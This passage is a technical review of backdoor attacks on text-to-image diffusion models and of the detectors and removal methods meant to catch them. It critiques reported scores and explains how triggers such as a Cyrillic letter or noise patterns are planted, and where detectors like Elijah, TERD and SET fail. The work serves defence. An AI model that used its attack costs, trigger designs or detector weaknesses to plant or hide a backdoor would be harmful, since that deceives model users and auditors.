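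### Two sets of suspicious numbers

BadT2I's patch attack and the Textual Inversion attack have identical scores on Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the patch result is more likely to be the mistake. A patch in the corner hides little of the scene, so PSR should stay high even if the attack fails more often. But the reported PSR fell from 89.7 to 67.1 per cent, even though the model's clean accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent.

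The Textual Inversion numbers are more plausible, since an attack that fails more often should preserve more of the scene. But extra failures alone can't explain the rise in PSR from 30.3 to 67.1 per cent. If the successful images had kept as little of the scene as they did on version 1.5, PSR would have reached only about 44 per cent.

EvilEdit has a similar but less obvious problem. Its clean accuracy and PSR on Stable Diffusion 2.0 are both listed as 76.60 per cent. The other attacks tested on both versions of Stable Diffusion all had slightly higher clean accuracy on 2.0, but EvilEdit's appears to have fallen by 6.4 points. Someone may have entered the PSR in both columns. If so, EvilEdit does less damage to ordinary images than the table suggests.

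These numbers all appear in the results table that accompanies the benchmark's downloadable models, in an August 2026 copy on AlphaNeural, a site that hosts AI models. Lin and colleagues published the final paper at NeurIPS in 2025, so if they corrected the scores there, this table doesn't include the correction. The download is also supposed to include GPT-4o's evaluation logs for each method, which anyone could use to recalculate the scores without generating new images.

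### Cheaper attacks on older models

Two attacks from 2025 reduce what the attacker needs. BadBlocks retrains only 18 million of the model's 1,066 million parameters, all in the final stages of the denoising network that enlarge the internal picture. Wu and colleagues used the same graphics card to compare the computing resources needed for BadBlocks and older attacks.

| Attack | Parameters changed | Graphics memory | Time for 20,000 samples |
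|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 1,066 million | 21.4 GB | 9.5 hours |
| BadT2I | 859 million | 18.5 GB | 7.5 hours |
| Rickrolling | 123 million | 7.0 GB | 3.2 hours |
| BadBlocks | 18 million | 5.6 GB | 1.4 hours |

According to its paper's abstract, BadBlocks needs 30 per cent of the computing resources and 20 per cent of the time of conventional attacks. These figures are correct relative to BadT2I, but BadBlocks needs 80 per cent of Rickrolling's memory and 44 per cent of its time. The comparison omits EvilEdit, which takes seconds.

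BadBlocks had success rates of 99.95 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 99.82 per cent on version 2.1 and 99.97 per cent on Realistic Vision 4.0, a variant made for realistic photographs. These rates aren't comparable with the benchmark's rates for objects, because Wu and colleagues judge success by similarity to a target picture. They measure similarity with LPIPS and SSIM, but give no cut-off with their results. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the SSIM was 0.69, compared with more than 0.99 for BadDiffusion's best outputs. Realistic Vision had a much better SSIM of 0.81 but almost the same success rate. The criterion must therefore accept rather imperfect copies, and it can't distinguish between the three models.

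The attack had little effect on ordinary images. FID rose from 17.98 to 18.78 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fell on the other two models, perhaps because the attack also trains them on COCO pictures, which would make their images more like COCO. Wu and colleagues report that attacking the whole denoising network at the same poisoning rate raised FID by 73 per cent, to about 31. But BadT2I, which also retrains the whole network, had an FID below 20 in the benchmark. The larger increase may therefore be due to training settings, and changing fewer parameters may not be what preserves image quality.

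*Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a success rate of over 90 per cent on several models with only ten poisoned samples, and includes a human evaluation. Ten samples is about what a personalization attack needs, and far fewer than the thousands used for BadT2I. Human judges avoid the problems of ViT and GPT-4o, but the success rate still depends on the target and the prompts, so it doesn't show that the attack is better than EvilEdit, which has a rate of 61 per cent.

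### Models with several text encoders

Many newer text-to-image models encode the prompt with more than one text encoder, so an attacker may have to change several of them. In a model with three encoders, if one produces an embedding for a cat while the other two still produce embeddings for a dog, the denoising network receives conflicting inputs.

*Tuning Just Enough* tested backdoor attacks on the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has three. Two are versions of CLIP, CLIP-L and CLIP-G. The third, T5-XXL, comes from a large language model and holds 85 per cent of the encoders' parameters. *Tuning Just Enough* retrained each encoder separately, as Rickrolling does, with a Cyrillic o as the trigger, and then tested every combination of altered and clean encoders.

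| Target | Encoders that have to change | ASR with those encoders | ASR with all three | ASR with small adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | All three | 97.8% | 97.8% | 99% |
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 76% | 77% |

For the whole scene, changing only the two CLIP encoders succeeded in 70 per cent of cases. T5-XXL was still passing on the original prompt, and in the other 30 per cent the result wasn't recognisable as the target. Users can run Stable Diffusion 3 without T5-XXL to save memory, and an attack on the CLIP encoders would probably work better against those who do.

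It is more surprising that backdooring CLIP-G alone is enough to replace an object. The position of the trigger may have helped. In the object test, the Cyrillic o replaces the o in "dog", so the two clean encoders process an altered word and may not represent a dog clearly. Placing the trigger elsewhere in the prompt would show whether CLIP-G can still replace the object when the other two encoders process "dog" intact.

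The action test changes "pointing" to "holding", "touching" or "kissing", for example in a picture of a boy and a dog. Its lower success rate may not be due to the backdoor. With all three encoders altered, the triggered images matched the target prompt with a CLIP score of 23.19, compared with 23.18 for the clean model. The clean score again presumably comes from giving the model the target prompt directly. If so, Stable Diffusion 3 may draw the action poorly, or the judge may fail to recognise it. However, CLIP is not very sensitive to actions, so a better check would be to run the judge on images generated from a prompt that explicitly describes a boy holding a dog.

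The last column of the table shows MELT, a version of the attack that leaves the encoders' weights unchanged and trains small adapters beside them. The adapters have at most 0.2 per cent as many parameters as the three encoders together. MELT does about as well as full retraining, but small differences between the methods mean little. On SDXL, for example, MELT scored 94.23 per cent for whole scenes and Rickrolling 90.38 per cent. These scores correspond to 49 and 47 successes out of 52, so the gap appears to be two images.

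### Do the newer scores fit beside the benchmark's?

The Stable Diffusion 3 results can't be added to BackdoorDM's table because the judges and prompts differ. For objects, *Tuning Just Enough* uses a classifier trained for each target as the judge and simple scenes written by ChatGPT as the prompts. It also doesn't report PSR, so it has no direct measure of how much of the scene was preserved.

The FID scores are more useful because *Tuning Just Enough* gives the clean model's score, 24.46. After the attacks with adapters, the score was between 24.29 and 25.01. Retraining all three encoders to replace whole scenes raised it to 25.99, the largest increase for that method. The damage therefore seems slight, at least on this measure.

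The clean baseline also varies between papers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an FID of 19.7 in *Tuning Just Enough* and 17.98 in the tests by Wu and colleagues, a larger difference than most of the attacks cause.

The CLIP scores that *Tuning Just Enough* reports for ordinary prompts look wrong. It gives clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 a score of 15.20 on COCO captions. In the benchmark, lightly altered copies of the same model scored about 27, and the badly damaged BiBadDiff model scored 13.9. The paper's scores for triggered images are in the usual range, so a different scale can't be the reason. The calculation may have paired the images with the wrong captions. If so, the score would be the same whether or not an attack had made the model ignore its prompts, so it isn't evidence that the attacks are harmless.

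Stable Diffusion 3 also uses a different denoising network. Older versions use a U-Net, which shrinks the internal picture and enlarges it again, while Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer, the design behind most language models. It is also a flow model, trained to move from noise to picture along a nearly straight path. An attack on the text encoders doesn't depend on these differences, because the network generates the image from whatever the encoders output. The high success rates are therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could plant a backdoor in the transformer itself.

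EvilEdit, for example, would need a new design for Stable Diffusion 3. It edits the separate cross-attention layers of a U-Net, but Stable Diffusion 3 passes the text and the image through the same attention layers, and the representation of the text changes along the way. BadT2I retrains the network, which should still work in principle but would take more compute because the networks are larger.

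A few other tests cover newer designs. *Tuning Just Enough* reports that an attack called TWIST made FLUX, a transformer-based model, generate cats instead of dogs by editing only one of its two text encoders. TWIST's code is not public, which makes the result hard to reproduce. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) tests a detector on backdoored U-Net and transformer models. Running BadT2I and an adapted EvilEdit on one of these transformer models, with BackdoorDM's prompts and judge, would give the first scores comparable with those for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

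## How well do Elijah and other detectors of noise triggers work?

Detectors of noise triggers make almost no mistakes in the papers that introduce them, but the results are less consistent when other researchers repeat the tests. Elijah, the earliest of these detectors, labelled nearly every model correctly in its own paper but did worse than guessing on some models in another paper. In BackdoorDM's retests, TERD, a later detector, made no mistakes, and Elijah's repairs seem to have worked on some models and failed on at least one.

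### Flagging a model, flagging an input and removing a backdoor

Papers tend to use "defence" for three separate tasks. Model detection checks whether a downloaded model has a backdoor. Input detection checks whether a particular input contains a trigger, which matters to a service that accepts starting noise from its customers. Removal tries to repair a model that is known to have a backdoor, as an alternative to throwing it away.

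Detection needs two scores, whether the cases are models or inputs:

True positive rate = (backdoored cases flagged) / (all backdoored cases)

True negative rate = (clean cases passed) / (all clean cases)

Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) swap the two names in *TERD*, so their true positive rate counts clean cases. Lin and colleagues do the same. The figures below use the definitions above.

A useless detector can still have high accuracy. In a test with 300 backdoored models and 30 clean ones, a detector that flagged every model would be 91 per cent accurate. Outside the laboratory, clean models presumably far outnumber backdoored ones, so false alarms matter more. If one model in 1,000 on a public website had a backdoor, a detector that flagged 5 per cent of clean models would raise about 50 false alarms for every backdoor it found.

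Measuring backdoor removal takes one score with the trigger and one without it. Scrambling the network's weights would remove any backdoor, so a fall in target fidelity means little unless FID stays about the same. The units also differ between papers. An and colleagues report relative changes, so an FID change of 0.03 means 3 per cent, while Lin and colleagues report the change in points.

### How Elijah reconstructs a trigger

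In a BadDiffusion model, the network's output for triggered noise contains a scaled copy of the trigger at each step. An and colleagues call this a distribution shift, and Elijah searches for a pattern τ that produces it. The search minimizes

Loss(τ) = ‖E[M(ε + τ, T)] − λ · τ‖

Here M is the network, T is the noisiest step, and E is the average over many samples of noise ε. The noise averages out to zero, which leaves the network's response to τ. The loss is small if that response is λ times τ. The search needs no pictures, and it takes little compute because it uses only the first denoising step.

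An and colleagues set λ to 0.5 after trying values between 0 and 1 on some of their models. This happens to be the right value for BadDiffusion, because the trigger's share of the network's output (c_t in the earlier formula) is about 0.50 at the noisiest step. Mo and colleagues describe 0.5 as a compromise between 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff, but the 1 appears to be a mistake.

This value fits the other attacks less well. The correct λ is 0 for TrojDiff, because the sampler removes the trigger, and about 1 for VillanDiffusion's ODE setting. A clean network should also respond to an added pattern with a λ of about 1, since its input at the first step is normally almost all noise. A test that uses only the first step may therefore detect little difference between a clean network and one backdoored with VillanDiffusion's ODE setting.

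Once Elijah has a candidate trigger, it adds it to fresh noise, generates 16 images and computes two features. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of images:

S = average of ‖x_i − x_j‖ over all pairs

Despite its name, the uniformity score is low when the images are alike. The other feature, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for noisy images. Given the candidate trigger, a backdoored model should produce the same noise-free target every time and score low on both. In a clean model, the candidate trigger usually produces poor images that differ from each other.

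An and colleagues use these features in two ways to decide whether a model is backdoored. If the defender has examples of clean and backdoored models, Elijah trains a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to separate them. If the defender has only clean models, Elijah sets a threshold that flags 5 per cent of them.

### Elijah's results in its own paper

The original test covered 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, including DDPMs, score-based models and latent diffusion models, with 13 samplers. The backdoors came from BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. The random forest, which was always tested on an attack it had not been trained on, was 98 per cent accurate for TrojDiff and 100 per cent accurate for the other two. Thresholds set using only clean models caught between 92 and 100 per cent of the backdoored models.

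These figures are better evidence about missed backdoors than about false alarms. An and colleagues kept a fifth of the clean models for testing, about 30 across all types. Even if Elijah classified all 30 correctly, its actual false alarm rate could be almost 10 per cent.

To remove a backdoor, Elijah freezes a copy of the network, M_f, and retrains the original, M, to reduce

‖M(ε + τ) − M_f(ε)‖ + ‖M(ε) − M_f(ε)‖ + ordinary training loss

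The first term trains the network to respond to triggered noise as the copy responds to the same noise without the trigger. The second term keeps the network's response to clean noise unchanged.

The third term is there because the first two did not fully remove the backdoor. With only those two, 20 updates disabled the attacker's trigger, but An and colleagues ran the search again and found a different pattern that still produced the target. A tester who tried only the original trigger would have reported a complete repair. A removal test should therefore measure the attack success rate (ASR) for the original trigger and also search for new triggers after the repair.

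The 99 per cent average fall in ASR mentioned earlier came from training with all three terms, and FID rose by 3 per cent on average. FID rose by 17 per cent for VillanDiffusion with ODE samplers and by 10 per cent for BadDiffusion on celebrity faces, but improved by 31 per cent for the latent diffusion models. The ordinary training can use pictures that the backdoored model generates without the trigger, and these worked as well as real ones. Fine-tuning on real pictures alone, without the trigger terms, left the ASR close to 100 per cent.

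The relative increases in FID may be larger than they look. If the bias is the same as that measured earlier for ImageNet photographs, using only 2,048 images per model would add about 20 points to any FID. A rise from 10 to 13 would then appear as a rise from 30 to 33, which is 10 per cent instead of 30.

### TERD cancels the unknown shift

TERD avoids having to guess λ. Its search compares two noisy inputs, x₁ and x₂, which contain the same candidate trigger r but different noise, ε₁ and ε₂. If r is the real trigger, the network's output minus the true noise should be the same multiple of r in both cases. Subtracting one from the other removes that multiple, whatever it is:

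Loss(r) = ‖[F(x₁) − ε₁] − [F(x₂) − ε₂]‖ − w · ‖r‖

F is the network, and w is a small weight that keeps the search from settling on an empty pattern.

Both x₁ and x₂ should also contain a little of the target picture, which the defender doesn't have, so Mo and colleagues search for the trigger in two stages. They start with the noisiest steps, where the target has almost no weight, and use random noise in its place. This gives a rough trigger after 3,000 iterations. They then use it to generate a picture in ten DDIM steps, treat that picture as the target, and refine the trigger for another 1,000 iterations.

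The reconstructed triggers are still far from exact. For BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10, TERD's trigger was a distance of 20.7 from the real one, and Elijah's was 32.9. Over 3,072 pixel values, that is a typical error of 0.37 standard deviations of the noise for TERD and 0.59 for Elijah. TERD did much better on TrojDiff, with a typical error of 0.08 compared with Elijah's 0.41.

To judge a model, TERD examines the trigger instead of the pictures it produces. It measures how far noise centred on the trigger differs from ordinary noise, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the noise has its usual strength, the divergence for pixel value i is simply

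d_i = r_i² / 2

TERD then computes the mean and variance of d over the whole image. A pattern that shifts every value by 0.5 gives a mean of 0.125 and a variance of zero. If the pattern shifts only 300 of the 3,072 values, the mean drops to 0.012, but the variance is no longer zero. By checking both features, TERD can detect small patches as well as patterns that cover the whole image. In a clean model, the search should end close to an empty pattern, and both features should be low.

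Mo and colleagues tested 100 clean models and 120 backdoored ones for each of three attacks, and both detection rates were 100 per cent every time. They stayed at 100 per cent on larger pictures of faces, with a classifier and thresholds set on CIFAR-10, and at poisoning rates from 2 to 20 per cent. The search took 11 to 24 minutes per CIFAR-10 model on one graphics card, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train such a model.

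TERD needed both its rough search and its refinement stage to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones accurately. With only the rough search, it flagged 89 per cent of the backdoored models but passed just 33 per cent of the clean ones. With only the refinement, it passed every clean model but flagged only 78 per cent of the backdoored ones.

### Looking for repeated pictures

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) searches for any pattern that makes the generated pictures resemble each other, without assuming how the network handles the trigger at each step. It flags a model if at least half of the pictures generated with the pattern are near-duplicates.

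Some inputs can also make clean models produce nothing but plain colour or static. Jiang and colleagues call these inputs natural triggers and exclude them by requiring the generated pictures to have a moderate amount of detail, measured by entropy. Without this requirement, detection accuracy fell from 97–100 per cent to 51–75 per cent.

The tests covered 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. Detection accuracy was 97 per cent for VillanDiffusion with ODE samplers on CIFAR-10 and 100 per cent in every other setting, including TrojDiff's class targets. Class targets are hard for a method that looks for repetition, because the pictures in a class differ. The reconstructed triggers produced the target class 71 to 73 per cent of the time.

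To remove a backdoor, Diff-Cleanse deletes the 1 to 2 per cent of the network's channels that matter much more for triggered noise than for clean noise, then fine-tunes the rest. FID rose by about 3 to 4 points, and the ASR fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. A cruder pruning method in the same test produced exactly the same falls in ASR on every type of model, probably because both methods reduced it to zero. The smaller falls would then reflect attacks with lower original success rates, rather than backdoors that survived.

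In *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, Truong and Le (2025) extend Elijah's idea beyond the first denoising step. They derive the correct λ at each step for each of the three attacks, and their search uses the first 50 steps. For BadDiffusion, their formula gives 0.5 at the first step, the same value as Elijah's guess, and they think this is why the guess works. A further search refines the pattern so that denoising proceeds in the same way from different noise. Their detector, PureDiffusion, flags a model if ordinary pictures differ from each other at least five times as much as those made with the trigger, and it also applies a divergence test like TERD's.

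Truong and Le report near-perfect accuracy. They find that Elijah and TERD work well only when the trigger is simple and the poisoning rate is high. This conflicts with TERD's perfect scores at a 2 per cent poisoning rate, so trigger complexity may matter more than the rate.

A practical limitation of PureDiffusion is that the right λ depends on the attack, which a defender doesn't know. The defender could try the formula for each known attack, or plant a practice backdoor in a copy of the model and measure λ there. Truong and Le suggest the second approach for defenders who can't see the model's parameters. But PureDiffusion searches for the trigger by calculating gradients through the network, which normally requires those parameters.

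### Why triggered noise is easy to recognise

TERD can also screen inputs. It compares how likely the input is as ordinary noise with how likely it is as noise centred on the reconstructed trigger, and it flags the input if the second is higher. When both kinds of noise have the same strength, an input x gets flagged if

r · x > ‖r‖² / 2

With an exact trigger, mistakes happen only when random noise moves the match by more than ‖r‖/2 standard deviations. For the small trigger in the earlier example, that happens about once in 130,000 inputs.

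Mo and colleagues tested TERD on 50,000 inputs and found no errors for any of the three attacks. When Lin and colleagues repeated the test in the BackdoorDM benchmark with similar search settings, TERD again caught every triggered input and raised no false alarms. This is good evidence that the method works on these attacks. The benchmark didn't test whether TERD can detect backdoored models, so it doesn't confirm TERD's scores for that task.

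Input detection is also the easiest of the three tasks, because the defender knows exactly what ordinary starting noise looks like. TrojDiff's triggered inputs are particularly easy to detect because the attack also weakens the noise. With the Hello Kitty trigger, the average squared pixel value drops from 1 to at most about 0.52, which is almost 19 standard deviations below normal for a small colour picture. A few lines of code could detect this drop without access to the model.

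DisDet, a 2024 method, relies on such differences. Jiang and colleagues describe it as separating poisoned noise from clean Gaussian noise by analysing its distribution. Truong and Le object that DisDet needs a set of candidate triggers, which defenders rarely have. The objection is fair if the aim is to inspect a model, but a service that screens its customers' inputs already has those inputs as candidates. A service that has no reason to accept noise from customers can avoid the problem by generating its own.

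### Elijah in other researchers' tests

Two of the later papers ran Elijah on their own collections of models. The table shows its results with a trained classifier. All rows are for CIFAR-10 except the last, which is for celebrity faces.

| Attack | An and colleagues, accuracy | Mo and colleagues, true positive / true negative rate | Jiang and colleagues, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% | 52% / 100% | 100% |
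| TrojDiff | 98% | 100% / 0% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers | 100% | 62% / 3% | 62% |
| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion | 100% | – | 50% |

The 100 per cent for TrojDiff in the middle column is uninformative because Elijah also flagged every clean model. For VillanDiffusion, Elijah flagged 97 per cent of the clean models but only 62 per cent of the backdoored ones, so reversing its classifications would have made it more accurate.

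A detector that does worse than chance is usually responding to a real difference between clean and backdoored models, but linking it to the wrong class. Here, the training examples may have been too different from the test models. Mo and colleagues trained TERD's classifier on five clean models and 50 with a single BadDiffusion backdoor. If they trained Elijah's classifier on the same set, it was tested on a different kind of diffusion model after learning from only five clean ones. In Elijah's original test, the classifier learned from about 120 clean models of several types.

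That can't be the whole explanation, because Elijah also did badly with thresholds based on clean models alone. It caught 22 to 58 per cent of the backdoored models and passed 50 to 68 per cent of the clean ones. Mo and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but Jiang and colleagues found the same weakness on VillanDiffusion while confirming Elijah's scores on the other two attacks. The weakness is also consistent with the value of λ being wrong for VillanDiffusion with ODE samplers.

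Jiang and colleagues also checked whether Elijah's reconstructed triggers produced the target. They did so 56 per cent of the time for BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10. The triggers never produced the target for VillanDiffusion with ODE samplers on celebrity faces, but Elijah still labelled all of those models correctly.

Elijah must have used some other difference between the clean and backdoored models in that case, either a subtler effect of the backdoor or something unrelated to it. In these collections, some of the clean models came from public websites, while the backdoored ones came from the attackers' code, so the two groups could differ in training time or settings. The control suggested earlier for FID, a clean model with the same fine-tuning, would help here too, because a detector that flagged it would be detecting the fine-tuning.

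### Did Elijah's repairs fail in BackdoorDM?

Lin and colleagues tested Elijah's removal step on four attacks with a cat as the target and concluded that its performance was limited. They report that the MSE from the target rose by 0.34 for BadDiffusion, 0.13 for VillanDiffusion, 0.04 for TrojDiff and 0.00 for InviBackdoor, the attack with an invisible trigger. A larger rise is better for the defender. The results are easier to interpret after adding these changes to the attacks' original scores and converting the FID changes to percentages.

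| Attack | MSE before | MSE after | Change in FID | Change in FID, An and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 0.36 | +2% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.16 | +11% | +17% |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 0.11 | +59% | +4% |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 0.095 | −67% | – |

The repair of BadDiffusion probably worked, since the resulting MSE of 0.36 matches what the benchmark measured when switching to the DDIM sampler disabled the same attack.

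VillanDiffusion's smaller rise may not mean a worse repair. Its MSE was 0.14 with the three fast samplers that disrupted it, so an MSE of 0.16 after the repair could also mean that the backdoor no longer works. The benchmark used VillanDiffusion's SDE version, as its settings confirm, so this attack was effectively BadDiffusion again, with the same trigger, target and poisoning rate. The attack therefore can't easily explain why BadDiffusion's MSE rose by 0.34 and VillanDiffusion's by 0.13. The repairs differed, however, because Lin and colleagues ran 11 epochs of removal for BadDiffusion and 50 for VillanDiffusion. Counting the triggered images that still showed the cat would settle whether either backdoor survived.

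For TrojDiff, the rise of 0.04 is impossible to interpret until someone settles the earlier doubts about its starting score.

The damage to TrojDiff's ordinary images is clearer, and it probably comes from running the removal for 500 epochs. Across the three main attacks, FID rose by 0.36 points after 11 epochs, 1.53 after 50 and 11.65 after 500, roughly in proportion to the length of the removal. An and colleagues needed fewer than five epochs to bring BadDiffusion's ASR to zero, and they warned that long removal could harm ordinary images. Three models are too few to prove that the length caused the damage, but rerunning the removal on TrojDiff for fewer epochs would test this and take little compute.

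Only InviBackdoor looks like a real failure. Elijah's repair improved the model's ordinary images but left the MSE unchanged, as fine-tuning without the right trigger would. Elijah's search probably never found the invisible pattern. Alternatively, the backdoor may have been too weak to begin with for the MSE to show a change.

### How varied were the test models?

TERD's perfect scores are based on few distinct backdoors. The 120 backdoored models for each attack were 20 copies of each of six combinations of trigger and target. Copies of one backdoor are likely to resemble each other, so a detector that catches one will usually catch the rest. If the six combinations were a random sample of all possible ones, a detector could catch all six and still miss more than a third of all possible combinations.

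The backdoored models used to test these detectors were not a random sample. The CIFAR-10 tests used four triggers, all bold patterns from the original attack papers: a grey box, a stop sign, Hello Kitty and a checkerboard patch. An and colleagues varied the size of a white square and the poisoning rate, and Elijah caught every model, but this shows little about other patterns. Each detector's designers also already knew the three attacks when they chose its formulas and settings.

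An et al. and Mo et al. found that attackers who knew how the detector worked mostly either failed to plant a working backdoor or badly damaged the model's ordinary images.

The near-perfect scores are therefore good evidence that a careful defender can detect three well-known attacks when their triggers are conspicuous, but weak evidence about later attacks. BackdoorDM includes a later attack, InviBackdoor, but tests TERD only on the three older ones. The only result for an invisible trigger is that Elijah apparently failed to remove it.

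## How well do detectors of text triggers work?

Prompts are harder to screen than starting noise because they can contain almost anything, whereas ordinary noise follows a known distribution. Detectors of text triggers therefore look for a trigger's effects, either inside the network or in the generated image. The best detectors catch nearly every prompt that makes a model produce one fixed image. They are less reliable when an attack changes a single object, and their false alarm rates are too high for a service where almost all prompts contain no trigger.

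### Attention maps and pictures that look alike

T2IShield, from 2024, examines the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the picture draws on each word. In an ordinary prompt, "dog" and "lake" have different maps. If a trigger replaces the whole scene, the words lose their separate roles and their maps become alike. The simpler version of T2IShield, called FTT, averages each word's map over the denoising steps and measures how much the maps differ:

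F = average of ‖M_i − M̄‖

M_i is the map for word i, and M̄ is the average of all maps. A low F suggests a trigger. Another version, CDA, compares the covariances of the maps. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can capture subtler changes.

UFID needs only the pictures. It makes several altered versions of the prompt, generates a picture from each and measures how similar the pictures are. If a trigger always produces the same portrait of a hacker, changing the rest of the prompt doesn't change the picture, so the similarity is suspiciously high.

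Both signals depend on the attack controlling the whole picture. EvilEdit might turn a dog on a beach into a zebra, but the beach stays, and the pictures vary as much as the prompts do. When Lin and colleagues plotted attention maps for two backdoored models, the maps were alike in the text version of VillanDiffusion, which produces a fixed picture, but distinct in EvilEdit. Lin and colleagues suggest that a finer check might work on EvilEdit, because the map for "dog" falls on a different animal.

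Detection scores show the same split. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and guessing scores 50 per cent. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 98 per cent for UFID on VillanDiffusion but 49.5 per cent on EvilEdit. The CDA version of T2IShield scored 86 per cent on VillanDiffusion and 50 per cent on EvilEdit.

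### Comparing the picture with the prompt

*BlackMirror* (March 2026) also needs only pictures, but it looks for objects that don't match the prompt. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists those in the picture. To reduce mistakes, the vision-language model makes several lists, and BlackMirror keeps the objects that appear in at least half of them. BlackMirror treats an object as suspicious if it appears without being requested, or if it was requested but is missing.

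Ordinary generators also add and omit objects, so BlackMirror then checks whether the mismatch persists. Suppose that a prompt asks for a dog in an umbrella, and the picture shows a zebra in an umbrella beside a tree. BlackMirror removes the umbrella from the prompt, because the model drew it correctly, and generates five new pictures. If the zebra comes back every time and the tree doesn't, the zebra is probably the target of a backdoor. For each picture, the vision-language model answers whether the object is present, and BlackMirror turns its scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability:

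s = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

In its second stage, BlackMirror flags a prompt if the average probability for any suspicious object is above 0.999. For missing objects, it uses 1 minus this probability. Without the second stage, BlackMirror flagged 93 per cent of clean prompts on average.

The table below shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that carry a trigger. Recall is the true positive rate, and F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

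| Attack and target | Precision | Recall | F1 | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, object | 83.3% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 14.3% |
| EvilEdit, object | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 10.3% |
| Personalization, object | 100% | 95.7% | 97.8% | 0% |
| Rickrolling, object | 96.2% | 100% | 98.0% | 4.0% |
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 66.7% | 100% | 80.0% | 28.1% |
| BadT2I, patch | 85.7% | 96.0% | 90.6% | 16.0% |
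| Rickrolling, style | 83.3% | 100% | 90.9% | 20.0% |
| BadT2I, style | 77.4% | 96.0% | 85.7% | 28.0% |
| **Average** | **84.8%** | **95.4%** | **89.5%** | **15.1%** |

In the same tests, UFID caught 80 per cent of triggered prompts and flagged 49 per cent of clean ones, so BlackMirror is a clear improvement. But BlackMirror's false alarm rates are uncertain. The paper's text gives rates below 5 per cent for BadT2I and EvilEdit, while its table lists 14.3 and 10.3 per cent. The paper also describes a set of 200 prompts for each attack, but the percentages in every row above match a test of 50. For BadT2I with an object target, for example, they match 4 false alarms in 28 clean prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate could be anywhere between about 4 and 33 per cent.

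The split between triggered and clean prompts is probably uneven because, as described earlier, a vision-language model labels the prompts by whether the trigger had its intended effect. The VillanDiffusion results are consistent with 18 triggered prompts and 32 clean ones, although 25 of the 50 should have contained the trigger. Up to seven of the nine false alarms could therefore be prompts that did contain it.

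### Changing how strongly the model attends to words

Li and colleagues' detector, SET, changes the model's attention and measures how it responds. It multiplies the cross-attention scores S (QKᵀ/√d in the earlier formula) by a factor λ before the softmax:

R(λ) = softmax(λS) · V

A large λ makes the model concentrate on the words with the highest scores, and a small one spreads its attention more evenly. SET uses 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20. During the first five denoising steps, it measures the mean squared difference between R(λ) and the normal response R(1). A small network then turns these differences into a point z. SET learns a centre c and a radius r from 1,000 clean prompts, and flags a new prompt if

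‖z − c‖² > r²

This method doesn't assume that a trigger pushes the response in any particular direction, only that it moves it away from normal.

Li and colleagues prove that for λ near 1, the average difference grows as Γ · (λ − 1)², and that clean and triggered prompts have different averages if their values of Γ differ. But the theorem assumes the difference in Γ that a detector needs. Different averages also don't guarantee that individual prompts are easy to separate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not be accurate far from λ = 1, where SET operates.

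The detector SET had an average AUROC of 95.1 per cent across five attacks, compared with 86.0 per cent for the best older detector. Its advantage was largest against IBA, an attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger.

Li and colleagues' tests with different settings are more worrying. SET's AUROC was 95.1 per cent with 1,000 clean training prompts, but it fell to 61.8 per cent with 800 and 44.5 per cent with 1,200. Using the first three denoising steps instead of five gave 42.0 per cent, and using seven gave 68.3 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that extra clean prompts can make the normal region too broad, but 200 more prompts should hardly turn a good detector into one that does worse than guessing. SET's training may be unstable, or its settings may suit these particular attacks. A defender without triggered prompts to test on couldn't tell which settings work. Repeating the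 tests with several random seeds, and choosing the settings on one group of attacks before testing on another, would show how reliable the 95.1 per cent is.

### Sudden changes in the predicted noise

Backdoor Sentinel uses the noise that the network predicts at each denoising step. With a clean prompt, the prediction changes gradually from one step to the next. A trigger can cause a sudden change as the picture turns towards the target. The detector measures

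TNC_t = MSE(ε̂_t, ε̂_{t−1})

where ε̂_t is the predicted noise at step t. From 500 clean prompts, it computes the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of this change at each step. It flags a prompt if the change exceeds μ_t + k_t · σ_t at any step it checks, with k_t between 2.5 and 6. The limit is tighter at steps where clean prompts vary a lot, because that is where Wang and colleagues found the clearest signs of a trigger.

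An auditor can use this method without seeing the model's weights if the company running the model shares its noise logs. The clean prompts and the prompts under test must use the same guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the picture. A service that lets users change this setting would need a separate baseline for each value.

| Attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Accuracy | AUROC |
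|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 93.8% | 96.7% |
| BadT2I, sentence | 91.2% | 95.8% |
| EvilEdit | 74.4% | 80.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.2% | 100% |
| DreamBooth | 74.9% | 81.3% |
| **Average** | **86.1%** | **90.8%** |

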